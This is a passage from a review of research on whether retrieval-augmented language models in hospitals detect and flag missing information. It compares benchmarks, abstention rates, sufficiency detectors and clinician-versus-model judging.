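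The software should supply the section and revision date, since it stores them with the document. The second half of the label is harder to get right, because staff would soon learn to ignore it if it appeared every time the hospital had deliberately departed from a textbook. The department could record its deliberate departures in the protocol, with the reasons, so that the label could distinguish "differs by local decision" from "differs, no reason recorded". Messages that say "no reason recorded" would then be the ones to send to whoever maintains the protocol.

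## Whether models flag missing information

In the invented ketoacidosis answer, the model made up criteria for transfer to intensive care instead of flagging that the retrieved passage had none. Ansari and colleagues' gap instruction does not distinguish three kinds of gap that call for different responses.

| Gap | Example | What would help the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Document gap: no hospital document has the answer | The hospital never wrote transfer criteria | General advice, labelled as such |
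| Patient gap: the question leaves out a fact about the patient | A clinician asks for a fluid rate without giving the child's weight | A question back |
| Search gap: a document has the answer, but the search missed it | The criteria are in a separate intensive-care policy | Another search |

A model can detect many gaps in patient information from its prompt, such as a missing weight when the protocol gives a rate per kilogram. But it cannot determine whether a rule is missing from the hospital's documents or the search failed to retrieve it. Suppose one hospital has no transfer criteria, and another has them in a passage that the search ranks eleventh when the software passes only the top ten to the model. The model could receive the same prompt at both hospitals, so it could not determine which one has the criteria.

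The search doesn't flag missing information either. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a search by meaning always returns its best-scoring passages, even if nothing in the collection answers the question, whereas a web cache reports when a page is absent.

The model can therefore justifiably write "the retrieved passages give no transfer criteria", but not "the hospital has no transfer criteria". A nurse who reads the second sentence may stop looking for a policy that exists. Software can help narrow down why the criteria are missing by searching again in different words. It can also put the whole protocol in the prompt, as the line-selection system from Ive and colleagues does, so that any rule missing from the prompt is also missing from that protocol.

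### What counts as sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer would be plausible given the information in that context. Sufficiency can be judged before the model has written anything, unlike support, which compares a passage with a statement already written.

The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a link between them. For example, a text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. A protocol with an obsolete insulin dose is sufficient for a question about the dose, so even a perfect detector of missing information would not flag it.

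Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult general-knowledge questions by hand, according to whether the context provided was sufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with 93% of their labels. They also tested five models from 2024 on the questions. On the 52 with insufficient context, the models abstained 50–73% of the time and answered wrongly 15–40% of the time. GPT-4o had the fewest wrong answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most.

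On larger question sets, models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is expected, because many of the passages contained the answer. The concern is that models also became more likely to answer when the passages didn't contain it.

Chen, Hua and Xiao quote Joren and colleagues' finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. The 66.1% rate is unusually high, as no model went above 40.4% on the hand-labelled questions. In their charts, Joren and colleagues also compare a no-context rate for a whole question set with an insufficient-context rate for only part of it. If the questions in that part are harder, their difficulty explains some of any such rise.

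The strongest models in the study still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages gave insufficient context. Joren and colleagues believe this is mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose those correct answers.

Joren and colleagues scored only whether a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained, so their results do not show how often a model would give labelled general advice and flag the gap, as Ansari and colleagues ask in their template. They count a correct answer from general knowledge as a success even if the model never mentions that the documents lack the information, which on a ward would be a missed flag.

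### Missed gaps and false alarms

Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. The insufficient passages often named the right people and places but left out the fact needed to answer the question. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is balanced accuracy, calculated here from the two error rates.

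| Model | Answered despite insufficient passages | Refused despite sufficient passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 0.71 |

SmolLM2 almost never refuses any question, so it rarely refuses one it could answer. Phi-4 has the best balance between answering and refusing of the twelve models, but it still answers two in five of the questions it should decline. Qwen3-0.6B flags missing information more often than the larger Llama model, mainly because it refuses more questions overall. The test did not include the frontier models that many hospitals use, which may well do better.

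The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common gaps are, which balanced accuracy does not take into account. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten ward questions has a gap in its passages. At Phi-4's rates, 1,000 questions would produce 60 correct flags and about 165 false ones, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

Under the same assumption, Qwen3-32B would miss about nine more gaps than Phi-4 but raise 59 fewer false alarms. Phi-4 would be the better choice only if a missed gap did at least about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio depends on what the system does when it detects a gap. A false alarm does more harm if it makes the system withhold a correct answer than if it only adds a flag beside the answer, which takes a few seconds of the clinician's time.

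Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples. In a fifth of them, all with insufficient context, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On questions that require several facts, the model declined 11.8% of the time before training and 2.2% after, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on DisentQA's "unanswerable" examples worked far better, but the passages in those examples were empty or plainly irrelevant.

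### Checking before the model answers

Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* suggests checking whether the retrieved information is sufficient to answer the question before the model generates anything. If it isn't, the software can search again or warn the clinician, so the main model does not have to detect the gap.

Chen, Hua and Xiao built a small detector, RINSE, for this purpose. It has three parts:

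- One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question.
- Another looks for a passage that offers an answer, not just the right topic.
- A small language model reads all the passages together, because the answer may be spread across several of them.

The software adjusts each of the three results for the number of passages, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. The whole check takes about 37 milliseconds.

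The researchers tested RINSE on pairs made from the same example, one with sufficient passages and one without, and counted how often it ranked the sufficient one higher. Guessing would score 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six sets of general questions, with a low of 0.684, while a frontier model asked directly whether the passages sufficed averaged 0.784. These scores measure only ranking, so a hospital would still have to choose a cut-off and would face the same trade-off between missed gaps and false alarms.

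The researchers also found that a careless test can make a detector look much better than it is. On one question set, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions came from unrelated topics, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage itself. Gaps in hospital sources mostly resemble the second case. A passage about ketoacidosis in children shares many words with a question about transferring a child with ketoacidosis, whether or not it includes transfer criteria.

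Chen, Hua and Xiao argue that training a model to abstain teaches it the limits of its own knowledge instead of how to judge the evidence. They support this partly with results on questions about invented news stories, which no model could know from training. On these questions, four methods that used a generated answer to judge whether the evidence was sufficient scored 0.503 to 0.520, while RINSE scored 0.773. A hospital's internal rules are similar in that models can't know them from training, though models do know much of the related medicine.

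A clinical system in women's health uses a different check. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to decide whether a question is within the system's scope. The network calculates a single score, called the energy, from the question's embedding. The system answers if the energy is low, which means that the question resembles those the guidelines cover. Otherwise, it should abstain or pass the question to a person.

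The in-scope training questions came from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines. A language model created difficult out-of-scope examples by rewriting such questions for other specialties, for instance by changing "uterus" to "prostate". Shankar and colleagues report the detection error, which is the average of the two error rates, or one minus balanced accuracy. On the difficult examples, it was 0.073 for the energy method and 0.102 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data. A method that only measured closeness to known questions had an error of 0.015 on unrelated questions but above 0.42 on the difficult ones.

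An error of 7.3% is low, but checking whether a question is in scope is a narrower task than finding gaps in the sources. The network takes only the question as input, not the retrieved passages. It could stop an obstetrics system from answering a question about prostate cancer. For a children's hospital, it would presumably class the transfer question as in scope, since the protocol covers ketoacidosis, and allow the model to answer with made-up criteria. Shankar and colleagues have not yet connected the method to a complete question-answering system or tried it with clinicians.

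### Asking what is missing

A yes-or-no check doesn't tell a clinician what to look for. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, instead ask a model to name the missing information and then check whether it is really missing.

1. Llama-3.1-8B receives the question and the text and states what is missing. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
2. Software compares the five statements by meaning and keeps the one most similar to the others.
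3. GPT-4o looks for that information in the text. If it finds it, the system judges the text sufficient, and otherwise insufficient.

The last step guards against the model reporting gaps that don't exist. In one example, the text said that the band Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour, and the question asked how much the band earned from the tour. In one run the model answered that the text was sufficient. In another it objected that the text gave total earnings and not the tour's share. The benchmark counts this objection as a mistake, though it is probably reasonable.

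On several sets of general questions, the method was more accurate than asking directly whether the text was sufficient. On questions about BBC articles, for example, its accuracy was 78.8%, against 63.9% for asking directly. On two other sets it was much less accurate than asking directly, including 57.6% against 78.1% on a part of FaithEval where the answers had been removed from the texts. The checker had accepted reasonable inferences that the benchmark did not count as answers. For example, a text about workplace hazards listed stress among those that teachers face, and the checker marked this as enough to answer what teachers are at high risk of. The benchmark's expected answer was "burnout", which had been removed from the text.

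Jain and Garimella then told the checker to demand an explicit match, and accuracy on FaithEval rose to 90.2%. We can learn little about false alarms from that gain, because a system that declared all these texts insufficient would have scored 100%. But their broader point holds for hospitals, which would have to decide how much inference to allow. If a protocol gives a rate per kilogram, staff can calculate the rate for a 20-kilogram child, so that information isn't missing. But many doctors would want a flag before anyone applied an adult potassium threshold to a child.

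### Passages that answer only part of the question

A passage can be accurate and relevant but less specific than the question. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied this in *CLADE* with questions about which disease a drug treats or must not be used for. For example, the right answer might be familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fat, while the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell".

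The researchers gave three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, pages that named only the broader family of diseases or pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Compared with having no page, the models declined to answer more often by 28.5 percentage points when the page mentioned neither, but by only 14.7 points when it named the family. About half of the extra answers they gave with the family page were wrong. When the page named the exact disease, 84–95% of the answers the models gave were correct, compared with 45–59% when it named only the family.

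Those comparisons involved different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that named the exact disease. One version replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, and another deleted the sentence that named it. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the page gave the family name, a partial answer, than when the sentence was deleted. When one page said only that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models in the wider study, which varied in size, picked a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

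The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. When the researchers removed the options, 17.5–45.0% of answers about such pages gave only the family name, as in "It treats pneumonia." That answer matches the page and is less likely to mislead a clinician than a specific guess, but she would still not learn that a detail was missing. A hospital protocol that says "replace potassium" without giving a concentration would create the same risk.

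When Rayeed and colleagues explicitly told the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category, abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages. It also rose by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, which reduced correct answers by 6.3 points. Like Zhou and colleagues' stricter "RELIED ON" wording, the instruction mostly shifted the models' behaviour across all cases instead of improving their choices.

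### Facts missing about the patient

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four recent models on 100 MedQA exam questions. One test removed the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct." The other removed the patient description and added "There is not enough information to answer this question." In both tests, Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that such an option was available.

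| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose a wrong option when the right one was gone | Chose a diagnosis or treatment when the patient description was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 12 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 6 | 15 |

The last column comes closest to testing what models do when patient information is missing. Even with a hint, the models answered 10 to 20 of 100 questions about a patient they knew nothing about. Most differences between models are too small to rely on with 100 questions, but a repeat with 300 gave similar rates, from 8.7% to 22.3%.

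Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because a question can remain answerable without the description. On MedMCQA, whose questions are short and often self-contained, the models chose an ordinary option 86–92% of the time after the same removal, and Afrasyab treats that result as a fault in the test. The MedQA test also doesn't measure false alarms. The original questions did not include the "not enough information" option, so a model that always chose it would have scored perfectly on the removal test.

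Afrasyab also tested open conversation, which is closer to how a clinician would use an assistant. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had the models reply. He used a judge model to check whether each reply acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or included a question. The table shows the share of replies that did none of these and gave a confident answer.

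| Model | Confident answers, judged by GPT-5.5 | Confident answers, judged by the three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the judge and close to last when other models were. It was also the most lenient judge overall, so self-preference explains only part of the difference in rank. Its approval of its own replies was 16 points higher than the other judges', and about 11 points higher after adjusting for its general leniency. With 50 conversations, the 11-point gap could be due to chance for GPT-5.5 alone, though the pattern across all four companies was statistically significant. The four-judge panel's ranking of the models stayed the same when Afrasyab left out any one judge.

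On a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians were stricter than most of the four judge models. The clinicians accepted 52% and 70% of the replies, while the judge models accepted 66–84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judge models approved. The clinicians may have held different but defensible views of good practice. For example, one may want an assistant to ask questions before advising, while the other may accept conditional advice that states its limits.

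The deletions were crude. Afrasyab checked the 33 different messages behind this sample and found that 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. One ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and Gemini noted the break, guessed the rest and gave a firm answer. A clinician who forgets to mention a child's weight usually still writes a complete sentence, which makes the omission harder to notice. Models could therefore miss more of these omissions on a ward than in this test.

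Some evidence suggests that a well-worded instruction helps. A team training a medical model for hospitals to run on their own computers wrote a prompt about missing context and mistaken premises. It tells the model to identify missing information that could materially change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, state its assumptions and invent no facts about the patient. The team tested the prompt with four models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote along with criteria for grading the replies. All four models scored higher with the prompt, both before and after an adjustment that penalizes long replies.

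The team does not report how large the gains were. The better scores may not come from better flagging of missing information, because the criteria cover the whole reply and the prompt also includes an instruction to check the request for errors. Still, the wording improves on Ansari and colleagues' instruction in one respect, because it limits flags to information that could change the answer. This gives the model a reason not to ask for everything it hasn't been told.

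A hospital could test such a prompt with pairs of questions about a child's fluid rate, where one version gives the child's weight and the other leaves it out. The model passes only if it answers the first version directly and responds to the second with a request for the weight. A third version could leave out something irrelevant, such as the ward's name, to catch a model that requests more information whenever a message looks short.
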